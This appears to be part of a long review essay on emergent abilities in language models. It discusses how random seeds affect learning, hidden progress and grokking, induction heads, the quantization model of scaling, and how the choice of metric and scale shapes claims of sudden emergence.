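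Success appears abruptly at a minimum capacity. At the smallest sizes no run could add the longer numbers, but a cluster of highly successful runs appeared once the models had three layers or two attention heads (the units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one), well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The exact onset is a little uncertain, since the appendix lists two-layer models among the most clearly bimodal. Failure in all 200 runs also doesn't rule out a low success rate, because a true rate of 1.5% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The evidence from one-layer models on the counting task is stronger. They counted almost perfectly up to the trained length, but none could count further, however wide they were.

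Switching to a smoother metric, as the Stanford group did, doesn't always remove a jump, because a failed run and a successful one can produce truly different models. The chance of success changes gradually, but nobody can measure it from a single run. The results also undercut the 2022 survey's practice of linking an ability to a particular model size. If three-digit addition in GPT-3 depended on the random seed, its appearance at 13 billion parameters may partly reflect a lucky run at that size or an unlucky one at the size below. Only OpenAI could check this, and it would have to train the models again.

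The formula may also explain curves that fall before they rise, which Wei had thought a change of metric wouldn't smooth out. On the counting task, average accuracy first fell and then recovered as the researchers made the models wider. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded at the intermediate widths. With invented numbers, if P falls from 80% to 50% while S rises from 70% to 85%, and failed runs score zero, the average drops from 56% to 43%.

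Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 numbers. Every model learned to do this perfectly, but only those that used both of their attention layers, rather than just one, could sort much longer lists. As the researchers increased the models' width from 32 to 80, the share of runs that used both layers fell from all of them to none.

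The researchers could also control the outcome without changing the model's size. With equally large random starting values in both layers, 26% of the models learned the method that works on longer lists. When the second layer's starting values were 30% larger, every model learned it, and when the first layer's were 20% larger, none did. The probability of learning this method therefore depends on the training setup as well as on scale. A developer who knows which setting matters can make the outcome reliable, but for most language model abilities nobody yet knows which one does.

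### How much luck there is in larger models

The Harvard experiments are limited evidence about the models in the 2022 survey. The synthetic tasks used very small networks and tested them on inputs unlike their training data, where two solutions can fit the training examples equally well but only one works on the test. The Qwen runs all started from the same pretrained models, so they show how often a model relearns something after losing its last layers, which may differ from how often full training teaches it. The two Qwen sizes also differed in training time as well as scale, since the researchers went through the data twice with the smaller model and five times with the larger one.

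Repeated runs at larger scales show much less variation. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. On benchmarks with more than 1,000 questions, the final scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues cite this study as evidence that results vary between runs even at larger scales, but spreads this small don't look like separate clusters of successes and failures. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) had similarly close average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

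These figures are averages over many questions, so they can hide the role of chance in learning single skills. If a benchmark tested 100 independent skills and each run had an even chance of learning each one, the scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points. The results from the ten models rule out that much luck, but they would not reveal a handful of skills that each run learns fully or not at all by chance, among hundreds that every run learns reliably.

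Studies of the Pythia family show how the two findings can fit together. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analyzed ten complete training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and training loss had spiked in both. But the runs often disagreed on individual answers. Agreement between runs settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so on four-option questions two runs chose the same answer roughly 62% of the time.

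In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what appear to be the same 50 runs. They found that the seed determined whether and when a model learned elementary skills such as continuing a repeated string, though all ten runs at the two largest sizes learned that skill. This is the best evidence that Zhao's pattern occurs in language models trained from scratch, but it covers simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters.

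For MMLU, no one has yet run the decisive experiment, which is to train several models long enough to see whether their scores jump at the same point. Madaan's ten models averaged 25.9%, about chance, when they had to answer with a letter. The same models scored 37.5% when the evaluators instead compared the probabilities of the full text of each answer. They had some of the knowledge but had not learned to use the answer format, the same skill that separated Zhao's reset models into clusters. The researchers then trained a single 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, both its accuracy with letters and the probability it gave the correct answer jumped. The ten smaller models had stopped at 210 billion tokens, so they can't show whether the timing of the jump varies between runs.

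### Averaged curves in animal learning

Psychologists faced a version of this problem much earlier. They traditionally plotted learning by averaging the performance of a group of animals, which gave smooth, gradually rising curves. In the 1950s William Estes warned that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same average. If ten rats each jump from 10% to 90% correct, one rat per session, the group average rises by a steady 8 points a session even though no rat learned gradually.

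In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam reanalyzed conditioning experiments and concluded that most individual animals improved abruptly and that the gradual curve was an artifact of averaging across them. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* found the same in mice searching for water. Each mouse improved quickly but at a different time, so the average curve looked continuous. The parallel with seeds is closest in experiments where people must discover a rule for sorting objects into categories. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* points out that the average at any stage combines people who have found the rule with people who haven't, just as the average over seeds combines successful runs with failed ones.

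But averaging misled the psychologists about individual animals, while scaling curves mislead because they are seldom averages. Readers took the jump between two single runs as an effect of model size. The models on a scaling curve are also separate networks, whereas a rat is the same animal from one session to the next. A rat's learning curve is therefore more like the progress of one model during its training.

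Some researchers doubt that individual animals learn in steps. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to the responses of individual rats learning to approach a food tray. Many began to respond late, but their response rates then rose relatively gradually. The data were fitted equally well by a model in which the learned association grows smoothly and the rat responds only once the association passes a threshold. This is the mirage argument applied to rats, and the choice of measurement matters here too. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) describes experiments in which mice had to lick at one tone and hold back at another. When the researchers recorded only whether a mouse licked, learning seemed to come late, but when they timed the licks, they found that the mice had begun to hesitate at the wrong tone much earlier.

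## Emergence as a change inside the model

The mice that hesitated at the wrong tone had begun to learn before they stopped licking. Researchers can look for hidden learning more directly in a neural network than in mice, because they can read every parameter and every intermediate number the network computes. This allows a mechanistic definition of emergence, in which an ability is emergent if a new internal organization explains it, whatever the shape of its benchmark curve.

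### A shorter description

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), from the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, is the fullest statement of this view. It starts from the physics of fluids. Water consists of molecules, but an engineer can predict how it flows through a pipe from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and mass. Physicists call these coarse-grained variables. They screen off the molecules, so once the engineer knows them, the position of each molecule adds nothing useful to the prediction.

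Krakauer and colleagues want the same for language models. To call an ability emergent, researchers should identify a small set of internal quantities that explains and predicts the model's behavior without reference to individual weights. They take this to be the point of Anderson's 1972 essay, and they state that it doesn't require an abrupt change. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

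- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organization with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into an organization that needs a new description.
- Compression: the system forms condensed representations and makes use of them.
- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of elements with which it encodes regularities.
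- Generalization: abilities gained on one task also work on different ones.

They also distinguish two sources of structure. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts produce something complex. A quartz crystal, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the structure comes largely from a complex environment, as with brains, economies and language models. Training adjusts each of a model's parameters separately to fit an enormous amount of text, so an impressive output may reflect what that text contained. Knowledge-in systems can still show emergence. Evolution shaped each bird in a flock, but three local rules (keep apart, align, stay close) explain how the whole flock avoids obstacles. For a language model, researchers would have to show both the internal mechanism and the overall behavior it produces.

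This standard is stricter than the one many physicists use. In *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, the physicist Ross McKenzie defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. Solid gold is shiny, for example, but a gold atom is not. According to McKenzie, nobody has established that discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. But by his definition almost everything a language model does is emergent, since no single parameter can add or translate.

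### Addition and the calculator

GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition doesn't settle whether the ability is emergent in the mechanistic sense, because two networks that work differently might both score 80% on the same test. One could in principle memorize the answers to all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers. The other could use the method taught in schools, which needs only the 200 combinations of two digits and a possible carry. A researcher could describe the second network in terms of digits and carries and ignore its weights. That description would also predict new behavior, such as success on longer numbers and particular trouble with sums like 457 + 548, where every column produces a carry.

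There is some evidence of this kind for small networks. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports Quirke and Barez's finding that transformers split multi-digit addition into parallel streams, one per digit position, and use different algorithms for different positions. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of GPT-3, whose weights are private.

A pocket calculator is a harder case for the definition because it has the coarse-grained variables. Digits and carries describe its behavior perfectly, and details about its transistors add nothing. But because engineers built in its functions, Krakauer and colleagues don't consider them emergent. They also don't consider it emergence when software works only once a programmer has written the last loop, even though its performance jumps from nothing to perfect.

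The definition therefore depends on a system's history as well as its internal structure. Suppose one network learns the school method from millions of sums and another learns the same method from web pages. Krakauer and colleagues say that if extensive training has "programmed" a property, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent." That seems to exclude the first network, and perhaps the second, depending on how many sums the web pages contained. Some studies call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. The Santa Fe standard brings back that criterion, along with the difficulty of deciding which training text counts as explicit training.

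They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using compact concepts to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy. In their view, a gifted mathematician is more than a large collection of calculators. The experiments below are about capabilities.

### Progress behind a flat curve

Some networks improve internally for a long time before their scores change. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed this with the sparse parity task. The network receives a string of random bits and must say whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. With 50 bits and three secret positions, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. A network that has found two of the three positions still does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time.

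Most of the networks Barak and colleagues trained made errors about half the time for a long period and then improved rapidly. Two results suggest that training was not simply searching at random until it succeeded. Random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but none of a million training runs succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same random weights also took similar times to finish, even when they were trained on different data.

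They found that training steadily strengthened the connections to the secret bits, with each adjustment favoring them slightly. They analyzed an idealized network in which this process can be calculated exactly. Suppose there are three groups of 1,000 bits, each +1 or −1, with one secret bit in each group. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the three sums. All the weights start at 1. During training, the weights on the 2,997 other bits stay at 1 on average, while the weight *w* on each secret bit grows at a rate of *w*². This gives *w* = 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is the share of the training time that has passed.

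| Training time passed | Weight on each secret bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.8% |
| 95% | 20 | 55% |
| 98% | 50 | 85% |
| 99% | 100 | 99.8% |

Halfway through, the weights on the secret bits have doubled, but accuracy is still near 50%. It rises only once those weights are large enough to stand out from the noise of the other 999 bits in each group. Barak and colleagues proved that a network of this kind with three or more secret bits has an error rate of 49% or higher for nearly all of its training.

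They call a quantity that reveals such progress a progress measure. It is computed from the state of the training process, such as the network's weights, and predicts how long success will take. They used the largest change in any weight since the start of training. The flat stretch also depended on the network's design. On the same puzzle, the error of two of their wider designs fell steadily from the beginning.

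### A network that adds on a clock

Grokking, in which a small network memorizes its training problems long before it can solve new ones, is a second case of hidden progress. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

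They then worked out how the trained network adds. It converts each number into a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their rotations. It does this with five hands that turn at different speeds. Many wrong answers fit one hand fairly well, but only the right answer fits all five.

Several interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple formulas based on the five speeds, its loss rose by only 3% and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered its loss by 70%. This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, because five speeds and a rule for combining them predict the network's answers almost without reference to its weights.

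Knowing the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to check how much of it existed earlier in training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five speeds contribute to its output, so it falls as the new mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with only those five speeds removed. It measures how well the network can do from memory alone, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the new mechanism.

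| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | begins to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The mechanism formed over 8,000 epochs in which the test loss didn't improve. The loss dropped suddenly afterwards, when the network shed its memorized answers, which had been interfering with the new mechanism on unfamiliar pairs. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pushing all weights toward zero. The circle method does the same job as memorization with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked.

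A model can make hidden progress without first memorizing its training data. The models in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) saw their training data only once and at first did poorly on both training and test problems. They gradually learned "quiet" internal features, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

None of this would have let an observer predict the jump on the clock problem. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Calculating restricted loss also requires knowing the five speeds, which they learned from the finished network.

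### Induction heads

Conversely, an internal mechanism can form abruptly but be barely visible in the model's overall loss. The best-studied abrupt change inside language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" several times and the current word is "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley". In the simplest version, one head labels each token with the token that came before it. A head in a later layer then searches for tokens labelled "Mrs" and copies what it finds, here "Dursley".

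Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the difference was less than 0.15. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. At that level, the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period of training.

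They checked whether the jump came from their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens, and found the same change when they examined the loss at every position. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving about 50 tokens into the text, whereas after the window it kept improving.

The pattern held across many model sizes, except in models with one layer, which can't form the two-step circuit. In-context learning of this kind is a good candidate for emergence in the mechanistic sense, but it is not emergent in the 2022 sense, because small models have it at about the same strength as large ones. It may also help explain the general ability to pick up tasks from a prompt. Lu and colleagues had attributed many emergent abilities to that ability, which itself remained unexplained.

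The causal evidence is strong only for small models. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that one layer was enough to form an induction head, one-layer models gained in-context learning. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. For the largest models, the researchers had only about 15 snapshots from training and no removal experiments. They acknowledge that large models might acquire a more general skill during the same period of training, such as combining information across layers, and that this skill could make both induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

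Later work looks for a simpler description of how the circuit forms. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the sudden drop in loss on a small task coincided with the formation of the circuit. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that training a simplified transformer changes its parameters along only 19 independent directions, and in their experiments just three of these accounted for the induction head. They also found that the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text. In this simplified setting, the model's positions along the three directions come close to being coarse-grained variables for learning, and they help predict when the induction head will appear.

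The formation of induction heads shows up as a small bump in the training loss. Olsson and colleagues point out that this is unusual, since the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, and the effect of learning something like arithmetic would be far too small to see.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the whole loss curve consists of jumps too small to see. It assumes that knowledge comes in discrete skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also assumes that models learn the most frequently used skills first and that the frequencies follow a power law, with the *k*-th skill helping on a share of tokens proportional to *k*^−(α+1). If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the reducible loss after *n* skills is roughly proportional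 to *n*^−α. If each skill also takes up the same number of parameters, that loss is a power law in model size.

For example, suppose α is 1, so that skill 2 is needed a quarter as often as skill 1, skill 3 a ninth as often, and so on. Suppose also that the loss on a token is 2 until the model learns the skill needed to predict it, and 0 afterwards.

| Skills learned | Loss over all tokens | Loss on tokens that need skill 16 |
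|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 15 | 0.078 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.074 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.037 | 0 |

The total loss falls by nearly half each time the number of skills doubles. Learning skill 16 lowers it by only 0.005, though the model goes from no ability on that skill's tokens to perfect ability. Anyone who saw only the middle column would fit a smooth power law and have no reason to suspect that every improvement was a jump.

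A smooth loss on ordinary text therefore does not prove that a model learns each skill smoothly. This matters for the mirage argument, which extends the smoothness of the scaling laws to the answers on a particular test. In the sum above, scores on a test of skill 16 would jump under any metric, including the log-probability of the correct answer.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data built to have this structure, a mixture of 500 parity puzzles with power-law frequencies. Networks could solve each puzzle only above roughly a certain size, yet the average loss still followed a power law. They then measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens across the Pythia models. On some tokens the loss dropped once, at a particular model size, but more typically it improved at several sizes.

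They suggest that most tokens draw on many skills, but acknowledge that this is an interpretation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one model per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise from the random seed. The real data therefore don't confirm the quantization model. But the counterexample still shows that smooth loss doesn't imply smooth learning, whether or not language works this way.

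More recent work supports a weaker version of the idea. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues in which separating a language model's loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs hidden in the average. It also describes rival explanations of why models learn skills in a certain order. Some researchers emphasize dependencies between skills, such as models learning component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

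If the quantization model is right, forecasters might be able to predict when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often that skill helps predict the training text. Performance would improve gradually on a task whose skills are spread widely along the frequency ranking, and would jump on a task that depends on a single skill or on several close together in the ranking.

### Eliciting an ability early

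The most direct evidence from trained language models comes from the Pythia runs in which the random seed determined whether and when a model learned simple skills. Baherwani and colleagues studied what changes inside the model when a skill appears. They used four tests, usually with one example each: copying a repeated string, finishing a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people receives something in a sentence.

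The first measurement used the continuous metric that the mirage argument recommends, the probability of the correct next token. This probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, so the scoring rule doesn't produce the jump. But the copies are 1,000 training steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, and a rise that took all 1,000 steps would look the same as one that took ten. "Abrupt" here therefore means within less than 1% of training.

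The researchers then compared the first copy that could do the task with the copy just before it. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and passes on information from the tokens with the most weight. The researchers recorded the attention weights in the later copy, imposed them on the earlier copy one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They then imposed the weights of the most helpful heads together, up to 16 of them, and the earlier copy could do the task. Changing the attention weights closed most of the performance gap between the two copies, so the earlier copy already had much of what it needed to use the information once its heads attended to the right tokens.

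On the copying task, two of these heads had changed from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending in clear patterns. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. Together, these patterns resemble the induction circuit.

This is better evidence than a coincidence in timing, because the researchers changed the mechanism and the behavior changed too. Its main weakness is that they selected heads by how much each raised the probability of the correct answer, then tested those heads on the same answer. They partly addressed this by comparing the heads selected on different copying examples. The sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, against about 5% by chance, but in one run the overlap was only 7%. A stricter test would select the heads on some examples and impose their attention weights on others.

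They also trained small transformers on artificial tasks in which the correct attention pattern was known. In one, each of 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops, and at one drop they examined closely, two heads had just learned where to look for one output bit. When the researchers biased attention toward the correct pattern, the loss fell smoothly almost at once. Longer inputs made the pattern harder to find. On another task, with 512 cells to search, models learned within 1,000 training steps with the bias but made no progress in 10,000 without it. More attention heads also helped, probably because each head is another chance to find the pattern. This may be why larger models learn such skills earlier and more reliably.

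The models are small and the skills simple, but the results give some evidence from inside the models that a jump in performance can reflect a real change. Hu and colleagues suggested such a change, in which one circuit overtakes another.

A study of an even smaller model gives weaker evidence. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked how long its words were, how many were real and how varied its vocabulary was. They found that early in training the output changed from fragments to words, a distinct transition that the loss curves didn't show.

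Hong and Hong argue that their measures escape the mirage objection because they are continuous. That is only partly true. Counting real words works much like exact match, since one wrong letter usually turns a word into a non-word. More important, all of these statistics describe the text the model wrote, so they can suggest when to look inside the model but don't show that its internal organization changed.

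### Internal measures are metrics too

Someone sympathetic to the mirage argument could reply that researchers who look inside the network still have to choose a metric. The experiments partly support this objection. In the modular addition network, restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before the jump, but a measure of how concentrated the weights were on a few speeds rose sharply during cleanup. A researcher who reported only the second measure would have described a sudden internal change. In the parity example, the weight on each secret bit grows continuously, but most of the growth comes in the last tenth of training.

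The two progress measures for modular addition also depend on hindsight, because Nanda and colleagues derived them from the fully trained network's mechanism and then applied them to copies saved earlier in training. The measures track how closely each copy resembles the final network, so they could miss a different mechanism that the network used earlier and then abandoned.

The objection holds against claims about how fast the inside of a model changes, because "gradual inside, sudden outside" depends on two choices of measurement, one for the inside and one for the outside. It is weaker against the claim that a particular mechanism explains an ability, because researchers can test that claim by intervening. They can remove the five speeds, knock out the induction heads or transplant attention patterns, and see whether the ability is lost or appears early. These results also need a score,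 but a change as large as accuracy falling from near perfect to chance doesn't depend much on which score they use.

The larger problem is that researchers have tested few abilities this way. Most of the abilities on Wei's list were reported in models whose weights outsiders could not inspect, and the careful studies concern small networks or elementary skills. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence is incomplete for every kind of emergence claimed for language models. Even their most suggestive case, a transformer that learned to represent the board from the moves in games of Othello, is uncertain. Another study found that the transformer's internal model of the board might be a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose legal moves.

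Some abilities may also have no short description. Krakauer and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who found very complex mechanisms behind even simple responses from the company's models, and who suggested that only an enormous causal graph could describe them faithfully. If an ability has no shorter description, it isn't emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' definition, no matter how suddenly it appeared or how useful it is.

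## Concepts that rest on one measurement

Krakauer and colleagues could therefore deny that an ability is emergent while Wei and colleagues called it emergent, even if both groups agreed on all the facts. Even people who all judged emergence by test scores disagreed about GPT-3's arithmetic, because exact match showed a jump and token edit distance showed a gradual climb on the same outputs. Emergence in the 2022 sense is metric-dependent, meaning that changing the scoring rule can change whether the concept applies to the same model outputs. Whether that is a defect depends on how a concept relates to its measure, which physicists and psychologists argued about long before language models existed.

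Two hypothetical models each answer 100 addition problems with five-digit answers, where each digit is one token. Model A gets 40 answers completely right, and its other 60 share no digit with the correct answer. Model B gets exactly one digit wrong in every answer. On exact match, Model A scores 40% and Model B scores 0%. On average edit distance, where lower is better, Model A scores 3 and Model B scores 1. The two metrics rank the models in opposite orders, so it isn't obvious which is better at addition.

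### The measure as the concept

The physicist Percy Bridgman would have rejected the question. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he held that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view called operationism. His main example was length. Surveyors measure it by laying rulers end to end and astronomers by using light, and Bridgman thought these procedures strictly define two concepts. People may use one name for both because the results agree wherever both procedures work. By this standard, the patchy model is better at exact-match addition, the sloppy model is better at edit-distance addition, and there is no further fact about which is better at addition. The dispute over GPT-3 would also disappear, because the ability that jumped and the ability that climbed gradually would be different abilities.

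Operationism requires researchers to write down exactly what they did, which would have prevented some of the confusion after 2022. But if a test defines an ability, it can't mismeasure that ability. When a model fails exact match for replying "The answer is 38" instead of "38", most people would blame the test, but an operationist can't. Operationism also multiplies abilities without limit. GPT-3.5 adds much better when the numbers contain commas, so addition with commas and addition without them would have to be separate abilities, as would addition under every new prompt.

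### The concept as a place in a network

Psychologists had a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which no single test defines. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a test by its construct validity, the degree to which it measures the trait, or construct, it is supposed to measure. They defined a construct by its position in a "nomological" (lawlike) network that links it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe, as Freiesleben (2026) explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. A test is valid if its scores correlate with the measures that the network links to the construct and not with unrelated ones.

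For addition, the network would include longer sums, sums with many carries, and word problems that need adding, but not skill at following a particular answer format. An evaluator could give both invented models these extra tests. Suppose the sloppy model's wrong digit always comes from the same mishandled carry, and it makes the same single mistake on ten-digit sums, while the patchy model fails every ten-digit sum and its 40 correct answers all appear in its training text. Then the sloppy model has learned most of a method for adding and the patchy model has memorized answers, so edit distance is the better measure of addition. Other results could favor exact match. Either way, the evaluator has a reason to prefer one score, which operationism can't provide.

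The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that relations to other measures seldom fix the meaning of a psychological term, and that correlations are not enough "no matter what their size". He requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because researchers have found internal mechanisms mainly for narrow behaviors. Addition, the case that started the dispute, is one of those behaviors, so Borsboom's standard may be usable there. Freiesleben also concedes that when scores contradict the relations a theory predicts, it is unclear whether to revise the test or the theory.

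Nearly every benchmark score rises with scale, so nearly every pair of scores correlates across models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied this problem with results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Factor analysis, which psychologists commonly use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities, produced one dominant factor that seemed to be little more than model size. Kearns instead built a statistical model in which scale affects the abilities and the abilities affect the scores, with some measurement error. This model predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than an existing method based on scaling laws. The correlation between scores also weakens many arguments about emergence. If five tests related to arithmetic all improve between 13 and 175 billion parameters, that is weak evidence that one ability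 arrived, because unrelated tests improve over that range too.

### Letting the use decide

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted the focus from the construct to the people who rely on the score. In their pragmatic view, a score is valid for a purpose if the evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from it. Someone who can easily spot wrong answers can use the patchy model, because 40 of its answers are correct, but not the sloppy one. A researcher who wants to know whether the next model will add correctly may learn more from the sloppy model, which is one digit away from the right answers. Wei's defense of exact match is pragmatic, because people who ask for a sum can't use one that is almost right.

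But a score's usefulness doesn't explain why it rose. A customer can correctly report a sudden gain in useful sums, and a forecaster a steady gain in correct digits, from the same GPT-3 models. If "ability" means nothing beyond these uses, the two have no common question to investigate. The pragmatic view is also hard to apply to dangerous abilities, because evaluators don't know what an attacker will want. Freiesleben similarly objects that the view leaves open what the test measures, and notes that even Kane thinks theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

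Some psychologists treat the network and pragmatic views as complementary, and that seems right for emergence. Wei was justified in keeping exact match as the target, because users want correct sums. But to infer that something sudden happened inside the model, he needed other evidence connected to the ability, such as the kink in the loss on the phonetic alphabet task.

### A smooth curve can be steep or straight

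Using continuous metrics, as many readers took the mirage paper to advise, doesn't settle whether a rise in performance is sharp. For a five-token answer with independent errors, expected exact match equals (1 − d/5)⁵, where d is the average edit distance. Converting one metric to the other therefore keeps the models in the same order and changes only the spacing between their scores.

Any steadily rising curve can be rescaled to make it straight or to make it look like a sudden jump. In the earlier example of six models, each with half the loss of the one before, expected exact match rose from 0.000006 to 0.69. Taking the natural logarithm of these scores, changing the sign and then taking the base-2 logarithm gives 3.6, 2.6, 1.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, which form a straight line. Plotting the chance of getting ten sums right in a row instead produces a jump, because that chance is below 0.1%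 for the first five models and 2% for the sixth.

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described a version of this problem in *On Interpretation of Interactions* (1978). An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another, as when extra study time improves recall more for one group of people than for another. Loftus pointed out that many interactions vanish under a monotone change of the response scale. Researchers don't know exactly how the probability of recall relates to the strength of a memory, so they can learn little about memory itself from such an interaction.

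The table applies his point to two invented tasks and two model sizes. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures.

| Scale | Task A, small → large model | Gain on A | Task B, small → large model | Gain on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1% → 8.3% | 7.3 points | 50% → 90% | 40 points |
| Log-odds | −4.6 → −2.4 | 2.2 | 0 → 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Logarithm of accuracy | −4.6 → −2.5 | 2.1 | −0.7 → −0.1 | 0.6 |

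Measured by accuracy, scaling up helped task B more than five times as much as task A. Measured in log-odds, it helped both equally, and measured by the logarithm of accuracy, it helped task A more than three times as much as task B. All three scales are continuous and rank the four results in the same order. Someone who calls B emergent and A a gradual improvement because B jumped is relying on accuracy as the scale.

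Some findings survive any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. If a small model does better on task A than on task B and a large model does the opposite, no such rescaling can remove the reversal. It also leaves falling curves falling and truly flat stretches flat. A claim that small models lack an ability therefore holds up better under rescaling than a claim that the ability appears sharply, as long as the small models' scores really are constant. The smaller GPT-3 models' scores on arithmetic were not constant, and a logarithmic axis would spread them out.

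A claim that an ability emerges sharply therefore needs a scale on which equal distances are meaningful. Accuracy in percentage points is such a scale for a customer who pays per correct answer, because each extra point is worth the same amount. Per-token loss qualifies because the losses on individual tokens add up to the loss on the whole text. Neither reason establishes that equal distances are equal amounts of ability, and an evaluator who picks the scale after seeing the curve can get almost any shape.

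### Five choices to report

Researchers who claim that an ability is emergent should report at least five choices. For each one, the table gives a case from the dispute in which it mattered.

| Choice | Where it made a difference |
|---|---|
| Task, including the prompt and answer format | Madaan's ten models scored at chance on MMLU when they answered with a letter, but well above it when evaluators compared full answers |
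| Scoring rule | GPT-3's sums jumped under exact match and climbed under edit distance |
| Horizontal axis | GPT-3's three-digit addition rises fastest above 13 billion parameters on a logarithmic axis, and below it on a linear one |
| Resolution | All four GPT-3 models did better than chance at sums when the Stanford group tested them on more problems |
| Summary over seeds | On addition, the most common accuracy of Zhao's small transformers jumped while the average rose more gradually |

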